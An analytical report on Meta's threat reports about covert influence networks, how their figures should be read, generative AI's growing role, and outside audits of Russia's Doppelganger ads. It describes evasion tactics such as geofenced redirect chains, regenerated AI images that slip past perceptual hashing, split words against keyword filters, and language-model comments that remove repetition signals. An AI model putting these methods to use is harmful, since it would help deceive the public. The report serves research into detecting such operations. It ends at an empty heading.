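# Meta's adversarial threat reports and generative AI in covert influence operations

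## How Meta finds, counts and reports covert influence networks

Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, regularly removes groups of fake accounts that governments, political parties and hired firms run to sway public debate, and it publishes reports on what it finds. These organised and usually covert efforts are called influence operations. The reports began in 2017, and since 2022 most of them have been titled *Adversarial Threat Report*. They matter because few outsiders can see data such as where an account's operator logs in from or who paid for an advertisement. Since 2023 Meta has also used the reports to assess how much generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, helps the operators. The reliability of that assessment depends on what Meta counts and what it leaves out.

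### What qualifies as coordinated inauthentic behavior

Meta calls the offence coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Torrey and colleagues, 2024) defined it as an organised attempt to sway public debate "for a strategic goal" that relies mainly on fake accounts. Most people still quote that definition, but Meta's binding policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, now defines CIB as an especially sophisticated kind of inauthentic behavior, built around false identities, whose operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. Inauthentic behavior itself means deception by a network of accounts under common control, intended to mislead Meta or its users or to evade enforcement.

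According to its change log, Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) once required that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current version has no such requirement, so, read literally, it could also cover an elaborate commercial deception under false names. The change may matter little in practice, because the CIB cases that Meta published in August 2026 were all political, but a running total that spans it combines networks that Meta judged under two different rules. The CIB count also excludes deceptive behavior that "doesn't rise to the level of CIB", which Meta routinely acts against, according to *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020).

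Meta removes a network because its operators coordinate and lie about who they are, regardless of what they post or whether they target foreigners or their own compatriots. The August edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that investigators linked to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria. Different accounts in one cluster posted identical narratives within a very short time, which Meta read as a sign of scripting. The posts backed Ukraine's military and warned of Russian influence in the European Union, views that anyone may post under their own name. The timing and repetition would have been a signal whatever the topic. Investigators combine such signals with technical traces and maps of how accounts connect. They then take down the whole network at once, since piecemeal removal makes it easier for the operators to come back.

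The rule is harder to apply when the people fronting an operation are real. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes social media managers in several African countries who ran Pages that posed as local news outlets, probably for clients in Russia and probably without knowing it. Many used their own accounts. Meta removed them for evading its checks on political advertising and for using fake accounts to return after a first removal.

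### From single announcements to half-yearly reports

The list of disclosures on Meta's transparency site begins with a September 2017 post on information operations, published when the company was still called Facebook. For the next two years, the company mostly announced removals as they happened. Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, reported that it had removed over 50 networks in the preceding year. Meta published monthly round-ups in 2020 and 2021, then quarterly threat reports from the first quarter of 2022 until the first quarter of 2025. By 27 August 2025, it had posted a notice that the format would soon change.

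Meta introduced the new format in December 2025 with a combined report on the second and third quarters of that year. It moved to two reports a year and added chapters on scams and on AI. The March 2026 report added drug cartels and "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. The August 2026 report added terrorist organisations, spyware vendors and attempts to misuse Meta's own AI models for hacking, so influence operations now fill one chapter of five. The report labelled "First Half 2026" covers influence networks that Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025, and the one labelled "Second Half" deals mainly with the first half of 2026.

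Meta alone chooses which cases to publish, and for years it warned that its reports were, in the words of Franklin and colleagues, "not meant to reflect the entirety of our security enforcements". The March edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) made an exception for CIB, where "we aim to report comprehensively on the networks we disrupt". This is a stronger promise than any in the 2024 reports, but it does not quite hold for operators who return after a removal. In August 2026, Meta wrote that it had removed multiple clusters linked to the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm behind Doppelganger (one of the two best-known cases, with the Chinese operation Spamouflage), but it gave figures for only one, as an example.

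### Reading a case entry

Most networks get an entry of a page or less, and the entries have kept roughly the same parts through every change of format.

An entry begins with the number of Facebook accounts, Pages (public profiles for organisations and brands), Groups and Instagram accounts that Meta removed. The count covers only what Meta linked to the operation on its own services, so it excludes anything the operators kept on Telegram, TikTok, X or their own websites. It is also a poor guide to the number of people involved, because one operator can run many accounts. For example, a for-hire network in Israel, which Meta described in August 2026, had 1,044 accounts on Instagram alone and used clusters of automated accounts to post comments. In many entries, Meta also says that automated systems had disabled some of the fake accounts before the investigation began, but doesn't make clear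 whether the total includes them.

Meta also reports followers, usually by saying that about so many accounts "followed one or more of these Pages", so an account that followed five of the Pages counts once. It gives a separate figure for Instagram, and the same person may be in both. The count includes bought and fake followers but leaves out people who saw a post without following anything. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin and Torrey, 2024) described an Iranian network aimed at Israel that had 48 Facebook accounts, two Instagram accounts and about ten followers. The network also commented under other people's posts, and the follower count doesn't show how many people read those comments.

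The advertising figure is the total the operators spent on Facebook and Instagram ads, given with the main currencies they paid in. Meta normally doesn't break it down by ad or date, or report how many people the ads reached. Some of the money may have gone on harmless material. For example, one network run from France and Spain bought patriotic but non-political ads to build an audience, then showed that audience unpaid political posts. The figure also excludes freelancers' wages and advertising elsewhere.

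Most entries say that the investigation "found links to" individuals in a country, such as Russia, sometimes to a named company, and occasionally to a state body, as with the Pakistani military's public relations wing in March 2026. Meta seldom gives the evidence behind these links, so readers usually can't assess them. An exception is the African case, where Meta inferred central direction because people who seemed to work independently ran the same or nearly the same ads, often within two days of each other, and disguised sensitive words in the same way ("4ng0la", "fr@nce"). Even when good evidence links a network to a contractor, the paying client can remain unknown.

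Entries often include a line on how Meta found the network. The August 2024 report included six new networks. One investigation began with a query from journalists at *Le Monde* and another with a tip from the FBI. A third grew out of an earlier case that a Georgian non-profit had reported, and a fourth drew on public research. Only two rested on internal work alone, by Meta's description. Meta has continued to use outside leads. OpenAI supplied the lead for a Russian network in the August 2026 report. Meta also removed thousands of accounts that the Taiwanese authorities had flagged, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*. The entries have no standard line for how long a network had been running before anyone noticed it.

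Finally, Meta publishes threat indicators, which are web domains, account names and other traces of an operation, so that other companies and researchers can look for the same operation. It now posts them in a public GitHub repository. In the 2024 reports, Meta sorted them by stage of an operation, from acquiring accounts and disguising them to engaging an audience and surviving removal. Indicators are the part of an entry that outsiders can use directly to find an operation elsewhere, but they don't show how many people it reached on Facebook.

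The entry doesn't include views or the number of people who saw the material. Meta has at least some of this information, since it specified in its updates on Doppelganger that particular ads were removed before anyone saw them. The entry also doesn't include an estimate of the networks Meta missed, which would be much harder to produce. Outside tips provide some evidence, because each one means somebody else noticed at least part of a network before Meta had dealt with all of it.

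### Two entries from 2024

A covert network can spend heavily on ads and gain few followers, as the network of LT Media, a Vietnamese firm, did. Franklin and colleagues reported that Meta had removed 112 Facebook accounts, 65 Pages and 49 Instagram accounts. The operation mainly attacked Qatar, in English, French and Arabic, for audiences in Lebanon, the United States, Britain, France and the Gulf. It ran a fictitious advocacy group and put up a billboard in Times Square. It spent around $1.2 million on Meta's ads, mostly in Vietnamese dong, and ended with no Instagram followers and about 38,000 Page followers, or roughly $32 per follower.

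The campaign may have failed, but its follower count can't show whether it did, because most people who see an ad never follow the Page behind it. The $1.2 million would have bought 600 million views at $2 per thousand, or 60 million at $20 (both prices are illustrative). The entry doesn't include enough information to tell which figure is closer, and even an accurate view count wouldn't show whether any viewer thought worse of Qatar afterwards.

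The follower count in the Moldovan entry probably misleads in the opposite direction, by overstating the network's reach. Franklin and Torrey described a network that targeted Moldova and was run mainly from the breakaway region of Transnistria. It posed as about a dozen Russian-language news brands and criticised Moldova's pro-European president. It spent about $4,000 on ads and had some 4,200 followers on its Pages and around 335,000 on Instagram, a surprisingly large number for that spending. The vast majority of the followers were outside Moldova, which Meta took as a sign of fake engagement. The investigation had also found links to people behind a service that sells fake likes and followers. Some followers abroad could have been real Russian speakers, but the link to that service makes Meta's interpretation more likely.

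Only Meta could supply that detail, and it usually doesn't. The same report has an entry on an Indian network with about 136,000 Page followers, which Meta says it removed before it could build an audience "among authentic communities". The follower count and Meta's statement could both be true if nearly all the followers were fake or otherwise irrelevant. But the entry has no figures on the followers' location or authenticity, so readers can't check Meta's conclusion.

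Set side by side, the published numbers hardly move together.

| Network | Accounts, Pages and Groups removed | Page followers | Instagram followers | Ad spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT Media, Vietnam | 226 | 38,000 | 0 | $1.2 million | Franklin and colleagues |
| Transnistria, Moldova | 51 | 4,200 | 335,000 | $4,000 | Franklin and Torrey |
| Freelancers in Africa | 139 | 621,400 | none listed | $107,300 | Meta, December 2025 |
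| For-hire network, Israel | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 | Meta, August 2026 |
| Fake think tank, Russia | 24 | 200 | 200 | $6,400 | Meta, August 2026 |

Ranking these five by size, by followers and by spending produces three different orders. Franklin and colleagues made a related point about noisy Russian campaigns, whose "presence alone does not equal influence". A follower count, whether high or low, is weak evidence of whether a network succeeded.

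### The running totals

As of August 2026, Meta says it has disrupted "hundreds" of CIB operations since public reporting began, but gives no exact figure. They came from 81 countries and targeted at least 135. Russia was the most frequent source with 53 networks, followed by Iran with 41 and China with 14, up from 39, 31 and 11 in December 2024. The United States was the most frequent target, ahead of Ukraine and France.

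The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an independent tally, counts 214 operations in 71 of Meta's publications from April 2018 to the end of 2025. It gives advertising figures for 156 of them, totaling about $22.7 million, with LT Media the fifth-largest spender. It lists 36 operations for Russia and 24 for Iran, both lower than Meta's totals a year earlier, and 15 for China, which is higher than Meta's total in August 2026. The counts differ partly because there is no agreed definition of a single operation. For example, the dashboard lists three networks tied to the Russian financier Yevgeny Prigozhin, all removed in October 2019, in a single row.

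The totals are no better as a measure of how much covert influence there is. Meta removed over 50 networks in the year to October 2019 and around 20 new ones in 2024. The drop could mean that fewer operations were attempted, that more went undetected, or that Meta put fewer investigators on the work, and the count of removals alone can't show which.

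## What the reports say about generative AI, and outside tests of the claim

Since 2023, Meta has changed its view of how much influence operations use generative AI and how much work it saves them, but not of whether it can still catch them. The evidence for the change is fairly good, since investigators can see AI-made faces and videos in the accounts they remove. The evidence on detection is much weaker, because the reports cover only the networks that Meta caught.

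### From "limited" to "near-standard"

Meta's *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) gave the company's first long assessment of generative AI and called its use by known threat actors "limited and not very effective". In 2019, Meta had already removed the first network known to use profile photos made with GANs, an older kind of image generator. By 2022, more than two-thirds of the networks it removed had accounts that probably used such photos. AI-generated video and audio were rarer. Spamouflage had used AI-generated newsreaders, and researchers had found what was probably AI audio in one of its doctored YouTube videos, which attracted almost no real users.

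Meta gave two reasons for expecting AI to change little. First, operators leave traces when they acquire, disguise and coordinate fake accounts, all before they post anything, so better content does little to hide them. Second, skilled operators had always had enough content but too few real people who wanted to follow them.

Meta's assessment changed little through 2024. In May, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted Mike Dvilyanski, Meta's head of threat investigations, as saying the company hadn't seen "a disruptive use of generative AI tooling by adversaries". In August, Franklin and colleagues wrote that AI gave operators "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains" and had not impeded Meta's ability to disrupt them. Their examples included a Russian network that filled fake news sites with what were probably AI summaries of other outlets' articles. Franklin and Torrey repeated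 the assessment almost word for word in December.

Meta gave no overall assessment in its next two reports, though it found AI use in several cases. The examples in Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) include a network in Ghana that used AI-written comments to simulate local support for a fictitious youth movement. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) mentions only one use of AI, for a Chinese network's profile photos.

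By December 2025, Meta was describing noticeably larger gains for operators from AI than it had before. It said that operators could now use some well-crafted prompts to do work that once required cartoonists, designers, writers and translators, and that many of the networks it disrupted were at least testing AI. But it had yet to see a "step change in threat actors' ability to evade our detections".

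The March 2026 report describes a network that used AI much more heavily than any before it, but gives no new general assessment of influence operations. According to Meta, the network, which it linked to the Pakistani military, used AI to pick targets, write in English and Urdu, develop a website and generate photorealistic "journalists" who appeared in video interviews. Meta mentioned AI for three of the six networks it described that month.

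Five months later, Meta called AI "a near-standard component of influence operation tradecraft". It said it had identified some use of generative AI by every network in the August 2026 report, from simple profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. It still considered its detection effective, but warned that defenders' advantage was "likely not indefinite".

The change is probably smaller than this wording suggests. Meta described AI content as once an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators. But a network that uses AI only for profile photos counts towards "every", and by that measure Meta had already found AI in over two-thirds of networks in 2022. The change is mostly in how operators use AI, which has gone from profile photos to whole personas, automated comments and video.

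Readers also can't confirm the word "every" from the case descriptions. Meta mentions no AI in two of the nine numbered entries, on the network run from France and Spain and on a Russian network that targeted countries from Moldova to Libya. It also mentions none for two of the three networks it describes separately under the organisations behind Doppelganger. Meta may have found AI use in all four and left it out for brevity. Without the details, nobody outside Meta can tell whether a network depended on AI or used it for one portrait.

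### Three claims, of which Meta has kept one

Meta's position in 2024 can be split into three claims: AI makes operators only slightly more productive, it doesn't prevent detection, and networks that use it don't win authentic audiences. The sentence from August 2024 covers productivity and detection. The claim about audiences comes from the 2023 assessment and from a separate remark by Franklin and Torrey that most of the networks removed in 2024 had "struggled to build authentic audiences".

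| Claim | 2023 and 2024 | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds little productivity | "Only incremental" gains | Operators do more with fewer resources | Some operators automate production and distribution |
| AI doesn't defeat detection | Meta can still disrupt networks | No "step change" in evasion | Behavioral detection remains effective |
| AI-using networks don't win audiences | Most networks struggle to find one | No "greater operational success" | No general verdict |

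Meta has never formally withdrawn its "only incremental" claim, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the August 2026 account of AI as infrastructure that produces and distributes material with little human effort per post. No report has contradicted the detection claim.

Meta has mostly stopped making the claim about audiences. In its two reports from early 2025, it said it had removed all six new networks before they built authentic audiences. In August 2026, it did not say this about any of the nine numbered cases, several of which had tens of thousands of followers. Meta may only have changed its template, but it no longer claims in general that networks using AI fail to find real followers.

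Meta's claim about audiences depends on its claim about detection. In December 2025, Meta explained that it hadn't seen efficiency gains lead to greater success because it was still catching operations early. If so, the networks most likely to have found an audience are those that Meta caught late or not at all. Meta has caught some networks late. In March 2026, it described an Iranian network that had been active since 2022, and a Russian one, linked to the Moscow news aggregator Ruposters, that had achieved "significant organic reach" with short videos. Meta mentioned no AI in either case, so they aren't evidence that AI helps.

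### What the August 2026 cases add

Meta picked out three trends in August 2026, and the cases behind them differ a lot in what AI did for the operators.

It called one trend "full-stack synthetic personas", meaning fake people with matching AI-generated photos, videos, biographies and written work. Its example was a Russian network built around a fake think tank, the "International Burke Institute", which posed as an academic body in Israel. The operators invented a "Burke Sovereignty Index" and used it to argue that some countries were losing their independence to the United States, NATO and the European Union. They created fake analysts, investigative journalists and former officials on Instagram, each with AI-generated profile photos and matching videos of the persona talking to the camera. They also uploaded fabricated papers by fictitious authors to real academic hosting sites.

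A fake analyst with a face, a voice and a list of publications is harder to doubt than one with only a portrait, and will pass a casual check. Creating such a persona used to take actors or a lot of editing. But the network ended with only a few hundred followers, so the personas seem to have attracted almost nobody on Meta's services. The network could still reach people elsewhere, because a fake paper on an academic site can turn up in searches long after Meta has removed the accounts that promoted it.

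The for-hire network in Israel used AI differently. Meta found that its operators had connected an AI company's model to clusters of automated accounts through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The accounts posted comments relevant to the content they were responding to. The operators called the system "Mother-Child" because many minor accounts served to raise engagement on a few main ones. The main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists, probably for several clients. They criticised candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, for example, and a small cluster discussed the New York mayoral race.

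This case matters more for detection than the think tank does. Crude comment networks are easy to spot because they paste the same text repeatedly. A language model can remove that signal by writing a different, relevant comment each time at almost no cost. But operators still have to create, connect and run the accounts from somewhere, and Meta found this network through its own investigation. By then the network had a large Instagram following, though Meta didn't report how much of it was real.

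The remaining trend Meta reported was AI video, which it found in Russian, Iranian and for-hire operations. In a network aimed at Armenia's June 2026 election, the people in the videos matched the operators' AI-generated profile photos. One likely AI persona, "Ani", was aimed at Armenians living in Germany and presented as a 25-year-old who divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan. An Iranian network used AI characters to criticise Azerbaijan's domestic policies. In 2023, Meta had seen no evidence of networks using AI video "widely and successfully". It now says they use it widely, and infers from the volume that operators find it useful, but has not said that they use it successfully. Forensic analysis could still identify most of the videos that Meta reviewed, but that does little to help people who come across them on their phones.

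The nine entries show no clear relationship between AI use and audience size. The Burke network used AI for nearly everything and had hardly any followers, while the Israeli network also relied on AI and had many. The two networks for which Meta mentions no AI had the most Page followers, about 184,200 and 64,600, and also the largest advertising budgets, so money probably explains more of the differences in audience size than AI does.

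### Why caught networks can't reveal the detection rate

Meta's main evidence that AI doesn't defeat detection is that its usual behavioral methods found the networks in its reports. But the reports include only networks Meta caught, so this would be true no matter how many others escaped.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 networks are active and half of them use AI. Meta catches 10 of the 50 that use AI and 40 of the 50 that don't, so AI has cut the chance of being caught from 80% to 20%. Meta's reports would contain the 50 networks it caught, and Meta could truthfully write that behavioral detection had found every one of them. The 40 AI-using networks it missed would not appear in the reports. Readers might even conclude that few networks use AI, since only 10 of the 50 published networks did.

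In this example, AI use among the caught networks stays low, but in the real reports it has risen. That rise counts against the idea that AI makes a network nearly invisible while many other operators don't use it. It is less reassuring once almost every operator uses AI. If all 100 networks used it, every network in Meta's reports would be an AI user found through behavioral detection, whether Meta was catching 90 of them or 10.

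Meta learned of some of the heaviest AI users in the reports through outside tips. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, alerted it to the Burke network and the network in Ghana, and an unnamed industry peer alerted it to the one in Pakistan. Behavioral signals may well have helped Meta map each network after the tip, but they hadn't led Meta to remove the network before then.

The same cases can also be read more hopefully. An AI developer can see what customers ask its models to write, so using AI may expose an operation that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Platforms can also alert developers. In March 2026, Meta reported that it had told OpenAI about a Russian network in Africa, which OpenAI then removed from its services. But Meta noted in December 2025 that operators often divide their work among several companies' models, leaving each company with only a harmless-looking fragment.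 An operator who runs a freely available model on their own computers leaves no record with the developer.

A better test would start with AI-using operations that somebody else had found and count how many Meta had already removed. Meta's reports have no such count. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* at least uses a sample that doesn't depend on platform removals. The company trained machine-learning models to identify covert pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X, then compared their activity in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It found operators using AI for images and translation, and adapting to avoid platforms' bot detection. The sample is biased towards accounts that the models can recognise, and it covers X rather than Facebook.

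### The under-1% figure

Meta's broadest figure on AI and elections comes from Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, he reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during that year's major elections, including those in the United States, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil (Clegg, 2024).

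The denominator is all misinformation that fact-checkers rated, so it may include health hoaxes and other items unrelated to an election. If, hypothetically, a quarter of it was political, AI could have accounted for almost 4% of the political part. The figure also counts ratings rather than views, so a fake seen by ten million people could count the same as one seen by a hundred. Fact-checkers rate only a selection of what people post. They had a category for altered photos, video and audio, but they can't easily tell whether a person or a language model wrote a false article. Clegg didn't explain how Meta decided what counted as AI content.

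This figure wouldn't measure covert networks even if it were perfect. Ordinary users post most of the false claims on any large platform, and a covert network can operate without making any. The Russian network in Africa, for example, mostly promoted real articles that already suited its purposes, and fact-checkers rate articles without assessing whether the people sharing them use false identities.

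The figure does count against the fear that obvious deepfakes would swamp the 2024 elections. There was some demand for them. Clegg reported that Meta's image generator had rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of the leading American candidates and President Biden in the month before election day, although many may have been jokes. He also told reporters that AI's low impact was very likely to change.

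Nobody can now produce a comparable American figure. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking programme and rely on notes written by users instead. Figures are still possible for countries where the programme continues, but they wouldn't be comparable with a 2024 total that included the United States.

### Does AI help operators produce and persuade?

Better evidence on productivity comes from outside Meta. In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren (2025) studied DCWeekly, a website with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet and began using generative AI in 2023. The site published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it adopted AI. The researchers also asked Americans to read articles from both periods and found that the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

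Producing more without losing persuasiveness is a real gain, and this site achieved it months before Meta first described the gains as "only incremental". Meta never said how large an incremental gain was, so the study can't strictly refute that description, but it does make the word seem too dismissive. The study covers one site with no comparison group, so new staff or money arriving at the same time could explain some of the increase. It also didn't study Facebook or Instagram, and researchers asked participants to read the articles, whereas getting people to read them is the hardest part for a propagandist.

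In the August 2024 case of AI-summarised news, the operators used a similar method to fill their websites. Franklin and colleagues reported that the network had about 300 followers on its Facebook Pages and 1,800 on Instagram. AI had solved the problem of writing the articles, but that wasn't what limited the network.

Persuasion experiments with newer models have the same gap. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which may not matter to a propagandist. But the participants had agreed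 to a conversation, whereas a covert network has to get strangers to stop and reply. The comments in the Israeli case were meant to make posts look popular, not to persuade anyone. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what operators could do with a willing listener than of what they have done.

AI developers can see how real operations use their models to produce content. In its first report on the subject, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI judged that the campaigns it had disrupted had not meaningfully increased their engagement or reach by using its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described operators as typically combining AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Operators still need those tools to reach an audience, and platforms can see activity there that AI developers can't.

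The network in Ghana is one of the few cases with evidence from both an AI company and the platform. OpenAI identified the comments as AI-generated, and Meta could see that they drew little or no engagement from real users. The network had about 880,000 Instagram followers but, as in the Moldovan case, the vast majority were abroad and probably fake.

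## Doppelganger and Spamouflage: Meta's account against outside evidence

Outsiders can check Meta's account of Doppelganger more closely than almost anything else in its threat reports. EU law requires Meta to keep a public archive of the ads it shows to people in the EU, and in 2024 an anonymous source leaked thousands of files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), one of the Russian firms behind the operation. This evidence supports Meta's conclusions about who ran Doppelganger, but it also shows that Meta displayed many more of the ads than its descriptions of blocked attempts suggest.

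### From a Facebook ad to a copied news site

Doppelganger takes its name from its websites, which copied the design of real news outlets and used similar web addresses. The operators filled the sites with fake articles meant to weaken support for Ukraine, then used Facebook ads to bring in readers.

Each ad needed an account or Page to run it. The operators used up large numbers of fake accounts, and in 2024 they began using more hijacked accounts and Pages, probably because these lasted a little longer. Followers of a hijacked Page could suddenly find it posting in another language.

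Meta described one ad from 2024 that shows how the rest of the scheme worked. The ad, aimed at France, asked what happens if you escape from stress with a glass of wine, and answered that doctors expect nothing good. It had no political words for a filter to catch. The link led to an unrelated web address that redirected visitors based on their location. Visitors in France landed on a copy of the magazine *Sciences Humaines*, with an article claiming that the French were drinking too much because of President Macron's alleged plans to send soldiers to Ukraine, while everyone else got a page of nonsensical text. Because of this restriction by country, called geofencing, a reviewer outside France who tested the link would not have seen the article. For other ads, the operators chained several redirects together, some through the link-shortening service TinyURL.

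The operators submitted the wine text several times with different pictures of a wine glass, probably made with AI. Many image-matching systems use a perceptual hash, a short code that hardly changes when somebody resizes a picture or adds a thin border, so a platform that has blocked one copy can recognise slightly altered ones. A newly generated wine glass gets a different code but works just as well in the ad. Meta published one version, which it had blocked before anyone saw it, but didn't say what happened to the others.

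Some of the other tricks made the ads worse. The operators broke up words to get past keyword filters ("U. kr. ai. n. e"), and they often told people to click a link but forgot to include it. Meta found AI images with six-fingered hands and a flaming burger. Shortly before the 2024 US election, the operators submitted ads that paired a croissant photo with political text, then a political photo with text about croissants, apparently to learn which part triggered the block.

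### Who ran it, and what Meta did

Meta disclosed Doppelganger in September 2022, at the same time as two research groups, EU DisinfoLab and the Digital Forensic Research Lab. That December, Meta named two Russian companies, Social Design Agency (SDA) and Structura National Technology, as the operators.

Later evidence supports that attribution. The EU sanctioned both companies in 2023, and the US Treasury did so in 2024. In September 2024, the US Justice Department set out its case in an affidavit. According to Meta, the department attributed early Doppelganger infrastructure to both companies and to ANO Dialog, a state-linked organisation that Moscow's city government founded in 2019. The US government seized some of the operation's domains, but the operators moved many of the sites to new addresses and hosts, sometimes in less than 24 hours.

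*Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation published by the news outlet The Insider in October 2026, provided more support. It was based on hacked correspondence between the agency's staff and Russia's Presidential Administration, and described a team of hundreds that included Foreign Ministry staff and graduates of MGIMO, a Moscow university known for training diplomats. In December 2024, Meta had reported links to people associated with MGIMO.

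By August 2024, Meta was blocking over 6,000 Doppelganger domains. It had also removed over 5,000 accounts and Pages since its previous update in May, or more than 50 a day. That rate reflects both how quickly the operators could replace their accounts and how quickly Meta could find them.

In its December 2024 update, Meta called Doppelganger "crude and largely ineffective in building authentic audiences on social media". This judgment covers only audience-building, and Meta had itself noted that Russian for-hire operators put little effort into that. Doppelganger could fail to build an audience and still put its message in front of many people.

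### What auditors found in the ad archive

Meta's Ad Library has archived all ads aimed at people in the EU since August 2023. Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin used it for *No Embargo In Sight*, an audit that the research group AI Forensics published in April 2024. They labelled more than 3,000 ads in 14 languages by hand and trained a language model to recognise ads that count as political under Meta's rules. The model scored 0.95 on ads held back from training, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also linked ads that copied, reworded or translated one another, so they could spot a campaign even if every ad came from a different Page.

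Researchers found 3,826 pro-Russian ads in France and Germany that resembled earlier Doppelganger activity. Meta had moderated fewer than 20% of them as political. Each ad reached about 10,000 accounts on average. The researchers added up the reach of each ad to get a total of over 38 million accounts, so an account that saw 20 ads was counted 20 times, and the number of different people reached is unknown.

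The leaked SDA files then let researchers test whether these ads came from the agency. In *Influence by Design*, Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) used files obtained by *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and Delfi Estonia. They judged the files authentic because the metadata was mostly intact, the names and dates fitted earlier investigations, and some files were still publicly accessible on the agency's online storage. They used perceptual hashes to compare 452 of the agency's cartoons with the pictures from 6,220 suspected Doppelganger ads, and found 76 of the cartoons in 360 of the ads.

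This ties those 360 ads, about 6% of the ones with pictures, directly to the agency. Attribution of most of the rest still depends on similarities in the Pages, wording and style. That evidence is reasonable, since many ads had no cartoon to match, but weaker than finding the same drawing in the agency's folder.

The files also included 480 screenshots of the tool advertisers use to manage Facebook campaigns. The researchers applied the prices and click rates in these screenshots to the larger set of ads. They estimated that the ads had drawn over 123,000 clicks and earned Meta at least $338,000 in the EU after the EU sanctioned SDA in July 2023. Both estimates assume that the screenshots were typical.

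A smaller count, Check First's *Unchecked Political Ads*, covers the weeks before the European elections of June 2024.

| Study | Ads | Period | Countries | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and colleagues, 2024 | 3,826 | August 2023 to March 2024 | France, Germany | Combined reach of 38 million |
| Check First | 275 | 1 to 27 May 2024 | Italy, France, Germany, Poland | Reach of 3.1 million |
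| Bouchaud and colleagues, 2025 | Over 8,000 | August 2023 to October 2024 | France, Germany, Poland, Italy | 123,000 clicks, $338,000 |

### Can Meta and the auditors both be right?

Meta counts attempted ads when it says that it blocks most Doppelganger ads. The auditors counted ads that ran, because ads that Meta blocks beforehand never reach the archive.

Meta's updates don't give the number of attempts, so nobody outside the company can work out what percentage it stopped. If it stopped 95%, the 3,826 ads in the 2024 audit would be the 5% that got through, out of about 76,500 attempts, or some 335 a day. That is a lot, but not absurd for an operation that lost 5,000 accounts and Pages in about three months.

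Meta's wording also allows that people saw some of the ads it caught. In August 2024, it wrote that it caught most of them "before they run or within hours after submission". An ad can reach thousands of people within hours. According to the press release for AI Forensics' 2024 audit, *No Embargo In Sight*, the ads that Meta did eventually moderate had between 2.6 and 3.6 million views. Those ads made up less than a fifth of the total, so they averaged at least 3,400 views each.

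Different dates explain part of the gap between Meta's account and the auditors' findings. Meta's stronger claim, that it blocked attempts "typically before anyone sees them", appears in its February 2025 report, after the last ads in the auditors' data. But its August 2024 claim overlaps with that data. The auditors had found 3,826 ads by the end of March 2024 and over 8,000 by October, so they found slightly more in the second period than in the first. The later data also covered Italy and Poland, which could account for some of the additional ads. Even so, the figures don't show an obvious drop in the months when Meta was reporting that its enforcement had badly degraded the operation.

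The auditors' figure of under 20% probably understates Meta's enforcement. It covers ads that Meta moderated as political, and may leave out ads that stopped because Meta disabled the account behind them.

Meta didn't address the audit's figures in its next two Doppelganger updates. It argued that repeated blocking had forced the operators to make ads that ordinary users couldn't understand. The examples Meta published fit that description, but Meta chose them, and the ads with the agency's cartoons were apparently clear enough to understand. Operators also often used the cartoons quickly, with 68% of the matched ones appearing in ads within a week of being drawn and at least three on the same day.

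None of the audits measured whether the ads changed anyone's mind. The first 3,826 ads alone had a combined reach of 38 million, so the 123,000 clicks estimated for the larger set come to at most about three per thousand accounts reached, counting repeats. Very few people went on to the copied sites. People can take in a cartoon's message without clicking, though, and the cost was small for a state-backed campaign. I would trust the archive more than Meta's description on how many ads got through, but I wouldn't rely on either to judge the ads' effect.

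### What the operators counted as success

The leaked files show that SDA judged Doppelganger's success partly by following press coverage and the reports that Meta and outside researchers published about it, according to the 2025 study. Lyndell describes a folder that staff compiled for the Presidential Administration, which included both posts that had spread a fake story and attempts to debunk it. Every exposure could therefore help SDA impress its client. Meta had suspected this in 2024, when it wrote that the operation gained more from its notoriety than from deception.

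The folder's best-known item was a false story that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought yachts. *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, a Russian newspaper, published it in late 2023, and an English version appeared on DCWeekly, the site in the persuasion study by Wack and colleagues. Within weeks, the American congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene had reposted it and JD Vance, then a senator, had alluded to it on a podcast. If SDA planted the story, it was a much bigger success than any of SDA's Facebook ads, and Meta's data would largely have missed it. But a contractor has an incentive to claim credit for a story that other people helped to spread. Lyndell concluded that the team had more failures than successes.

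The files and correspondence also add to what Meta reported about AI. The 2025 study lists ChatGPT among the tools SDA used for its campaign material, and Lyndell reports that strategists used AI to identify each country's most sensitive issues, while designers made deepfakes. Meta could not see the planning, so when it cited Doppelganger in 2024 as an example of "only incremental" gains, it was judging only the part of the work that reached its platforms.

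### Doppelganger since late 2024

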